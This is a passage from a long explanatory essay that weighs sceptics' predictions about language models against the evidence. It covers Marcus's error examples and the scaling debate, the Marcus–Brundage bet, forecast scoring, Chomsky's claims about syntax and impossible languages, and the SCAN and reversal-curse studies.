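The newer model got between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on questions that the 2020 version of GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI had not added the answers by hand, and the model did as well on those. He described a cycle in which a critic presents a question that a model fails as proof that it lacks true intelligence, a bigger model answers it correctly, and the critic finds a slightly harder question.

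Marcus answered the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had probably gone up, but saw "zero qualitative change". He also passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only questions the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that only the new model got wrong. When Davis ran all the questions from the article, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had become worse.

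A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model gets any question of this kind right 45% of the time, about the share of successes in the log, and its successor is no better. If someone asks the successor only six questions that the old model failed, it will still get 2.7 right on average, and four or more about a quarter of the time. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but four and a half out of six is still weak evidence of progress. Marcus and Davis's own filter biased the results the other way, because discarding the questions that AI Dungeon could answer made GPT-3 look worse than it was.

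The second comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of size. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by further training GPT-3 on human ratings, so any improvement over the 2020 version could have come from that training.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a reader of Alexander's post gave it all fifteen questions, the nine that GPT-2 had failed and the six that GPT-3 had failed. It answered them all correctly. The questions had been on the web for years, but mostly next to the wrong answers, so copying those answers would not have helped much. The reader also reworded a couple of the questions, and GPT-4 did just as well.

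### What Marcus and Alexander disagreed about

Alexander's main claim, that later models would fix the published mistakes, was correct, and Marcus hardly disputed it. Marcus focused instead on general kinds of failure, such as bad reasoning about physical objects or other people, and pointed out that he and Davis had listed these in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, before they had heard of GPT-2.

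Marcus and Davis claimed that new mistakes would remain easy to find. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was "basically the same architecture but with more data". Alexander declined the bet in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find plenty.

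They were right about GPT-4, which soon made mistakes such as naming the wrong word as the third in a sentence. The claim is harder to judge for the models of 2026, because neither side specified how many attempts it should take to find a failure. Marcus expected "fewer absolute howlers per attempt" from GPT-4, and thought breaking it might take three paragraphs when one had been enough for GPT-3. If that trend continues for long enough, failures will no longer be easy to find, but he gave no figure at which he would concede.

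Marcus and Alexander mainly disagreed about whether scale could produce a causal model of the world. Marcus said that a big network would not develop one on its own, and that if one ever did, he could retire. Alexander put the chance that scaling would be enough at close to 50%. He estimated that GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the human brain and GPT-3 1,000 times smaller, though he called the estimate irresponsible. GPT-2 reasoned badly and GPT-3 somewhat better, so he saw no reason to conclude that a still larger model must fail.

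He also doubted that people have the clean kind of world model Marcus had in mind. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. Adults make similar mistakes when they are tired or dreaming. In his view, pattern-matching becomes a world model when there is enough of it, so world models come in degrees and may sometimes fail. One child is a small sample, but the comparison does show that a silly answer doesn't prove the ability is missing.

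The fifteen questions cannot settle this disagreement, because Marcus expected language models to get many of them right without developing a causal model. Evidence from inside networks, such as the Othello and taxi models, is more relevant but mixed.

### The scaling hypothesis

The opposite forecast was already in print before Marcus and Davis's article. Researchers at OpenAI had measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as the model grows. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) calls such a regular relationship between scale and performance a scaling law. With enough data, the relationship for size was approximately

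L ∝ N^(−0.076)

where *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of weights. Making a model ten times larger lowers its loss by about 16%, and going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should lower it by about 30%. The formula does not indicate what a model with 30% less loss will be able to do.

Gwern Branwen took that further step in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3. Branwen had expected the gains from scaling to shrink at around 100 billion weights, but they did not. The hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a scale that nobody could yet afford. If so, understanding would not need the special machinery Marcus wanted.

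Branwen also proposed a mechanism, in which a network contains many small programs competing to predict the text. One might memorise sums while another actually adds. Memorising is easier at first, so a small network trained on little data ends up with the memoriser. But the internet contains far too many sums to store. As the data grows, the memoriser must either make mistakes or take up more of the network, and at some point adding becomes the more efficient way to predict. Branwen called networks "lazy", meaning that they learn properly only when hard and varied data forces them to. This inflationary forecast predicts that a network which fails by shallow matching at one size will use a general method at a larger one. The digit-by-digit addition in current base models partly supports it.

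Some people who had been impressed by GPT-2 disagreed. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would more easily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen wrote that "the curves have not bent". That was true, but the curves measure loss, and the doubts in the blog post were about reasoning.

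The Inverse Scaling Prize was the most direct attempt to find exceptions to Branwen's claim that everything gets better as models get larger. In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which models steadily get worse as they grow. They awarded eleven third prizes and no first or second prize. In one winning task, the model is told to treat π as 462 and then asked for the first digit of π. Larger models were more likely to answer 3. In another, the model has to end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending. Deflationists would expect such failures, since a model that has learned more text has stronger habits to overcome.

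Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then ran the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion weights. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose again. They suggest that each task contains an easier one as a distraction, such as completing the saying. Small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the easy one, and the largest do what the question asked. This is a fairly good result for the scaling hypothesis, though the four exceptions refute the claim that everything improves with size. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have predicted the wrong direction for six of the tasks.

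### Reasoning models

In 2022 people discovered that GPT-3 did much better on some tests if the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step". Davis got a wrong answer with this prompt on his first attempt. He wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 gave step-by-step reasoning that a new cow would take nine months to be born, so the answer was nine months.

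After reasoning models arrived in late 2024, a corrected mistake was weaker evidence for the benefits of scale. Early in 2025, Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of all the American states with their populations, areas and median incomes, and the standard model, GPT-4o, left several out. Another writer gave the same request to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and got all fifty. Alexander had advised waiting a year or two for a bigger model, but o1 was already on sale, and it differed from GPT-4o mainly in how it was trained and in spending more computing time on each answer.

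Both sides called this vindication. Marcus had said for years that adding data would not be enough. In July 2025 he argued that o3 and Grok 4, two newer reasoning models, had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit rules that he recommends. He said these systems get part of their strength from tools such as code interpreters, which follow rules exactly. Defenders of scaling could answer that the network is still a transformer that learned by trial and error, and that Branwen had described GPT-3 in 2020 as a big part of the picture, not the whole.

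Both sides are partly right, and both have quietly changed their forecasts. Pretraining alone did not produce the largest gains after 2024, so the simplest version of "size solves flubs" is wrong. But in 2020 Marcus proposed a system centred on cognitive models. A code interpreter is not a model of how cows, tables or people behave, and nobody built such a model into o3 by hand.

Alexander's written forecasts show why the dispute is hard to score. He gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted artificial general intelligence would descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3, and 66% that it would do so without anyone deliberately adding systems like those Marcus favours. He gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift, apart from bare necessities such as sensors and a longer memory for text. He did not say whether reinforcement learning on long written reasoning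 would count as a paradigm shift. He was also 97% sure that by 2030 Marcus would admit that some language model was significantly better than those of 2022, and 66% sure that by then a model would make few or no embarrassing errors of practical reasoning.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus eventually made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, they published a list of ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

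| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything; answer questions about a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably produce bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines |
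| The most able people | With little or no human help, write Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

At these odds, someone who cared only about money should take Brundage's side if they put the chance of success above 91%. But both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so they are betting on who picks the charity. They also said that nobody should infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. A panel of judges will decide the bet. The mathematical task has a precise test, agreed later, in which an AI must convert all twenty papers it is given.

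Brundage can still win the bet if AI fails two of the tasks. The obvious candidates are writing books and screenplays of prize-winning quality, and if AI fails both, it must do all the others. Three of those forbid made-up material, so much of the bet depends on whether AI can avoid hallucinating.

With a year left, the mathematical and gaming tasks look the most promising for Brundage. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog post that scored its author's own forecasts in August, reports that AI agents had by then found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, which is harder in some ways than translating a proof somebody else has written. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable completed *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which the author compares to the time a ten-year-old would need. On the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, though, agents with software built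 for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. GPT-6 Astra is better at learning unfamiliar puzzle games. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning between moves.

The strongest case for a discovery is AI's solution of one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in September 2026. The judges will have to decide whether a proof is a scientific discovery and how much people helped. The code task is less certain. By April 2026 models succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours, but writing 10,000 lines without a bug is a far longer job with a stricter standard.

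In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that machines still could not avoid making things up, and that they could not write novels or articles worthy of a Pulitzer. He had twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet against forecasts of superhuman AI, and Musk had not responded.

### How the forecasts scored

If sceptics had been right about where the technology was heading, most forecasts of rapid progress should have proved too optimistic. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The comparison included forecasts by its author, Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence by 2030 was a serious possibility.

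| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models finish 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
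| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting political events, were among those who underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd reckons that something they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there has been none.

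Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace midway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of test scores in percentage points. Scores on many benchmarks grow exponentially at first, so going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, and a low score can become a high one faster than expected.

Forecasts were fairly accurate over one year but poor over two, when reinforcement learning had more time to have an effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The one bad miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where models scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

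Marcus also made one clearly wrong prediction, about what machines would be able to do rather than whether they understand. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the sort of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

### Capability and understanding

Almost nothing Todd scored is about understanding, and revenue certainly isn't. Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but did not claim that it would show understanding. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more...*, Steven Pinker doubted that each new model would avoid the blunders of the last, and added that avoiding them would not show that people's command of language works like a GPT. That is reasonable, because a machine could understand language in some different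 way, or answer well without understanding it.

It does not help Marcus as much, because he used the blunders as evidence. In 2020 he inferred from GPT-2's answers that the system had "no idea what it is talking about". For the inference to work, a system without understanding must be more likely than a system with it to say that four plates with one cookie each hold 24 cookies. If the only possible answers are 24 and four, a system with understanding must then be more likely to say four. A correct answer may be much weaker evidence than a wrong one, because there are many ways to get a simple question right, but it must be some evidence if the wrong answer was.

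Marcus could fairly reply that single answers never mattered much and that he cares about the rate of failure across new questions. That would be a better measure. But if a high failure rate counts against understanding, a falling rate would count in favour of it, whether the improvement came from more data, human ratings or reinforcement learning.

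## Noam Chomsky's predictions about syntax and impossible languages

Like Marcus, the linguist Noam Chomsky is a nativist. He holds that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of built-in limits on what a human language can be like. In March 2023, a few days before GPT-4 came out, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote in the New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that language models have no such limits. Much of the essay is about morality and the nature of science, but it also makes two testable claims. They wrote that systems like ChatGPT "may well" misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", and that "these programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

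### Who is talking to whom

In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would do the talking. Without "Bill", "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that other people would do the talking, and that it's no use because John won't listen. English speakers understand "John" as the object of the last "to", even though nothing follows it.

Most verbs don't behave like this. In both "John ate an apple" and "John ate", John is the eater, and the second sentence just leaves open what he ate. Chomsky and colleagues suggest that a program working by analogy might interpret the "stubborn" sentence in the same way, to mean that John refuses to talk to anybody. They think children get it right because children have rules about sentence structure.

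Within 40 minutes of someone posting the essay on the forum MetaFilter, in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a user called justkevin had asked ChatGPT about the sentence. ChatGPT replied that John won't listen to others and that it is "difficult or impossible to communicate with John", which is the correct reading. This is only one answer, and ChatGPT's training text probably included explanations of the sentence, which Chomsky had used in his books since the 1980s. But Chomsky and colleagues gave no evidence that ChatGPT misreads it, although their essay includes a long conversation with ChatGPT about Mars.

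In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested three other constructions with gaps more systematically.

| Construction | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board movement | Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday? | Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved Ann yesterday? |
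| Parasitic gap | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon. | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon. |
| *That*-trace effect | Who did you say that Sue loves? | Who did you say that loves Sue? |

The acceptable parasitic-gap sentence means that the speaker knows which person John will soon annoy by talking to them. "Who" fills two gaps, one after "talking to" and one after "annoy", and the first gap is allowed only because the second is there.

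Ziv and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the two versions at the word where they differ. A model succeeded on a pair if it gave the acceptable version a higher probability, by any margin. Seven of the eight models, including BERT and GPT-2, failed on the great majority of pairs. The exception was Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, which was trained on about 9 trillion tokens. Ziv and colleagues equate that with more than 800,000 years of the language a child hears.

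The failures are relevant to their question of whether a learner without built-in grammar could pick up these rules from a child's experience. In one sample of 11,308 utterances addressed to children, none had the form "Who did you say that loves Sue?" and only two had the acceptable form with "that". Children hear almost no examples of either form, yet they grow up to accept only the second.

Llama's success matters more for the essay's claim about ChatGPT, because Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data", and Llama was trained on a great deal of text. Ziv and colleagues also acknowledge that newer versions of ChatGPT seem to handle *that*-trace sentences. They suggest that the amount of training text, linguistics papers about the construction, or the later stages of training may explain this.

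The seven failures are also weaker evidence than they look. People nearly always say whom something annoys, so a model might give "you" a high probability after "annoy" even if it had some grasp of the rule. And the supposedly unacceptable sentence is passable in casual speech if it means that the person John is talking to is going to annoy you.

Other researchers ask chatbots whether a sentence is grammatical. One study found that ChatGPT's judgments correlated significantly with those of both laypeople and linguists, according to *Grammatical intuition of ChatGPT*, a post on the blog Language Log. A harder example comes from critics who asked models to pretend that "glart" can mean a group of aliens or the action of pleasing, and then to judge "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts". The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, say they weren't sure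 of the answer themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics wanted, and added that the answer could change if "glart" treated its subject and object as "like" does, not as "please" does. Futrell and Mahowald don't generally approve of judging models by single prompts, but a system with no grasp of syntax would be unlikely to add that caveat.

### What makes a language impossible

To turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A child who had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who singing can dance?", but children do not seem to consider this rule, which depends only on word order. The correct rule depends on how words group into phrases. Chomsky's followers think that the grammar of every human language depends on phrases. They call a language impossible if its rules ignore phrases and, for example,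 count words. Anyone can invent such a language, but in their view no child could acquire it in the normal way.

For example, in "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", the ending "-s" is attached to the verb. An impossible version of English might put it four words later:

He clean his very messy bookshelf -s.

The essay's evidence that models learn such languages easily was a link to a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. They had found that recurrent networks, which predate transformers, learned to match verbs to their subjects even in partly reversed sentences.

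The evidence that people cannot learn "impossible" languages is less clear than the term suggests. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and others in which adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Chomsky's supporters cite the same experiment because the real and impossible versions engaged different brain regions.

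### GPT-2 on altered English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested Chomsky's claim on the small version of GPT-2. They trained it from scratch on BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child hears, and trained other copies on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffled the sentences, some reversed them in whole or in part, and some moved the verb's ending to four words or four tokens after the verb. They did five training runs on each version. They stated that the results would support Chomsky if the models learned every version equally well, and would count against him otherwise.

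They measured learning by perplexity, which is

e^L

where *L* is the model's prediction loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Randomly shuffled sentences had the highest, followed by sentences shuffled in a fixed but arbitrary way for each length. The reversed versions were much closer to English, and for the counting rules Kallini and colleagues call the differences "quite minimal". GPT-2 predicted the verb ending better in its natural place than four words later, but it did learn to expect it in the later position. Kallini and colleagues replaced the internal activity for a singular subject with that for a plural one to see where the network kept track of the ending. GPT-2 used the same kind of mechanism for the natural rule and the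 counting rules, but took longer to learn the counting rules.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) interpret these results very differently in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They point out that the only really hard versions were random or had a separate arbitrary word order for every sentence length. Any learner would struggle with those, and GPT-2 learned several of the others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 study, reply that every altered version was harder than English.

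Both descriptions are accurate. "Equal facility" is false if it means no difference at all, but the differences were smallest for the counting rules, the ones most relevant to Chomsky's theory. In 2025 the linguist Tim Hunter raised another objection, that Kallini and colleagues had not compared the impossible languages with languages whose rules are based on phrases. Their control version put the ending directly after the verb, and a learner can also treat that as a rule about position.

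### Why later studies disagree

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with Wikipedia text in nine languages and six alterations of each. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (27 on average, p = 0.892). Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, got a more mixed result with GPT-2 and translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. Eleven of the real languages were easier than all their altered versions. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made the text very slightly, but not significantly, easier. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three tokens.

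Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Yang and colleagues found a fairly reliable difference between a language and its own scrambled versions, but no clear boundary between all real languages and all altered ones. The second comparison is a very demanding test because languages also differ in other ways that affect perplexity.

The results also depend on which alterations are tested. Kallini and colleagues think that GPT-2 learns best when words that help predict each other are close together. Shuffling separates such words, while reversing a sentence keeps neighbours next to each other. This fits much of what Ziv, Lan and Chemla found. Swapping neighbouring words made the text harder in eight of their nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so in only two. They also tried swapping only the first and third words of each sentence, which can hardly change an average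 over the whole sentence.

They also counted every win equally, however small. Many of the learning curves were almost identical, so chance differences in training could decide which came out ahead. The computing time they report suggests that they trained one model per version, while Kallini and colleagues trained five. Ziv, Lan and Chemla list other differences, such as tokenization and training schedule, and argue that a sound measure of how easily a model learns a language should not depend on such details. That is a fair requirement, and the measure doesn't seem to meet it. Kallini and Christopher Potts nevertheless propose, in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), that researchers might eventually use models' difficulties as evidence about which languages people could learn. At present, that evidence would vary with how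 each research group trained its models.

The type of network may matter too. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 and a recurrent network on reversed English and on English that placed the negation according to whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. GPT-2's loss on reversed text was up to 2.25 times its loss on normal text, but on BabyLM it learned the odd-or-even rule about as easily as English. The recurrent network showed little difference on either. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence, but it may help explain why the 2020 study of recurrent networks misled Chomsky about GPT-2.

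*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on the matching normal text.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
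| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn impossible languages nearly as well as natural ones, provided the alteration that makes a language impossible follows a rule the model can work out. If so, Chomsky's claim is more accurate for large models than for the small one that seemed to refute it.

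But size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen model has a smaller gap in every row than a Llama model six times its size. The Llama and Qwen models had also trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw any altered English. Chomsky's theory is about how children learn a first language, and these models were more like English speakers learning a code.

### Two disputes between the same people

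The "stubborn" sentence is relevant to understanding, because someone who thinks John is refusing to talk has misunderstood it. Regular mistakes of this kind would be evidence against the inflationary view, and regular success is some evidence for it.

The claim about impossible languages is the better scientific prediction of the two. It is bolder, and Kallini and colleagues could say in advance which result would count against it. But it concerns whether models learn language as people do, not whether they understand it. Futrell and Mahowald think it is hard to maintain that the leading models "do not understand language at all", and they could keep that view whatever the result, because they also think a model need not be limited to possible languages to be informative about human language. A woman who taught herself to read English backwards would understand ordinary English just as well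 as before. Sceptics can accept either result too, since a program that only matched patterns might still find some patterns harder than others. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about understanding, whichever way they come out.

Being able to learn an impossible language is different from being unable to recognise one. Linguists invent such languages and know that nobody speaks them. Chomsky and colleagues treat the two issues as one. They call the failure to distinguish the possible from the impossible the "deepest flaw" of language models, and they apply this criticism to physics as well as grammar.

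Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that even the dispute about human learning is partly about words, because the two sides mean different things by "explain". A model that learned the *that*-trace rule without any built-in grammar would show one way such learning is possible, but not that children learn it that way. Much of the argument comes from treating an explanation of how children could learn the rule as either worthless or as good as an explanation of how they do.

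## Problems built to be new: SCAN commands and ARC puzzles

Chomsky's essay was about which rules a learner can pick up. A related prediction is that a system that only recombines familiar patterns will fail when it must apply a rule to new material or work out a new rule on the spot. Researchers can test this by inventing new problems.

The prediction is older than language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". They argued that people build thoughts out of parts according to rules, so anyone with the parts and the rules can think both. A neural network that learns associations might get one sentence right and miss the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could carry out such rules, but said that the rules would then explain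 the ability and the network would only implement them. A single success therefore can't refute them, because a defender can say that the network is carrying out rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence from the following thirty years as inconclusive.

### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions. The commands use only 13 words, and there are six actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

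LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Every word does the same job wherever it appears. If ⟦x⟧ stands for the actions that command *x* calls for, then

⟦x twice⟧ = ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧

and similar rules cover "and", "after", "around" and the rest. Anyone who knows the rules can carry out all 20,910 possible commands, including ones they have never met.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. They tried 180 designs, and the table gives the accuracy of the best one on each test.

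| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training commands included "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left", but "jump" appeared only on its own. The networks then failed at "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left", because turning left is also part of the answer to many other commands, such as "walk left". The network's vector for "run" was close to its vector for "look", with a similarity of 0.73 out of a maximum of 1. The closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15, so the network had not learned that jumping is the same sort of thing as running.

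The comparison with people is a little unfair, since an English speaker already knows that jumping and running are both actions, and the network started out knowing nothing. Lake and Baroni accepted this and added some combined commands with "jump" to the training data. With eight of them, the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. This gradual improvement is better evidence for the sceptics than the 1.2% score, because a learner that had grasped "twice" should not need dozens of examples with "jump". But memorisation can't explain the successes either, since a network trained on only 4% of all commands was right on about 93% of a random sample of the rest.

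Other designs did better on SCAN. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, best known from image recognition, generalised better but made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement on the "jump" test from a network with separate parts for what a word means and how it combines with others. This improvement supports Fodor and Pylyshyn more than their critics, because the designers had built in some of the structure.

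In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published COGS, a similar test with more natural sentences, in which a network must turn each sentence into a logical formula. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the new combinations.

Three years later, SCAN's inventors reported in *Nature* that an ordinary transformer could match people at this kind of task with the right training. They trained it on a long series of tiny invented languages. In one of them, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", and the network had to work out "dax fep" from a few examples of other phrases. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorizing them. People answered correctly about 81% of the time and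 the network about 82%, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. It still failed when SCAN required longer answers than those in its training, and on COGS sentences with new structures.

So a network with no built-in grammar can learn to combine new words, which refutes the strong claim that such networks can't. Sceptics can still say that it needed special training that people don't need, although children also get years of practice with new words.

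Language models get a lot of practice from pretraining. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a GPT-3 model 14 solved examples that showed how to break a SCAN command into smaller commands and solve those first. The model scored at least 99% on every version of the test, including the one with longer answers, where ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 16%. SCAN is a poor test of the newest models because its commands and answers have been on the web for years. But coding systems in 2026 routinely handle tasks similar to "jump twice" when a programmer defines a new function and asks for a program that calls it repeatedly.

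### The reversal curse

The next failure involves a very simple rule. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

These figures alone don't prove much, because far more web pages mention Tom Cruise's mother than introduce Pfeiffer and then name her son. So Berglund and colleagues also invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives examples of their training sentences, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". One set of sentences always put the description first, and another put the name first. After further training on the first set, GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions,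 but when asked for the description that went with a name, it was right 0.1% of the time.

The cause seems to be the way these models learn. Training on "A is B" raises the probability the model gives to B after A. In a consistent system, Bayes' rule would then fix the probability in the other direction:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B)

But next-token training doesn't enforce this. The network has separate routes from A to B and from B to A, and the sentence trains only one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, scored about 80%. Changing the training method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

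More text alone does not remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, which says that a few words are very common and most are very rare. A model can be trained on trillions of tokens and still encounter many facts only once or twice, always in the same order. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions.

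This looks bad for the inflationary view. Someone who understands "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" knows that both descriptions fit one person, and should be able to answer a question that starts from either one. People do have some trouble with reversals, such as recognising a foreign word but being unable to recall it when speaking, but their accuracy doesn't usually fall from 97% to zero.

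Defenders reply that the failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If a user types that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" and asks what he composed, the model answers correctly, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledged. The model can therefore make the inference but can't look up a stored fact in the reverse direction. This is a good reply to the claim that models can't grasp that "is" works in both directions. It is a weaker defence of what happens in training, where the model apparently stores a sentence without drawing an obvious conclusion from it.

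The reversal curse wasn't a dividing prediction either, because neither side seems to have forecast it, although it fits the deflationary view better. Two of the researchers came across it while working on another paper, according to the acknowledgements in *The Reversal Curse*.

Most of these numbers come from models of 2023 and 2024, so today's gap may be different. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models still generally drew more conclusions from facts in the prompt than from facts they learned by further training. The difference shrank when the researchers had the model write out what followed from the facts and added those conclusions to the training text. Reasoning models can also work around the problem by listing likely people and checking each one in the easy direction. That would make the curse less visible without removing it from the weights.

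### ARC puzzles

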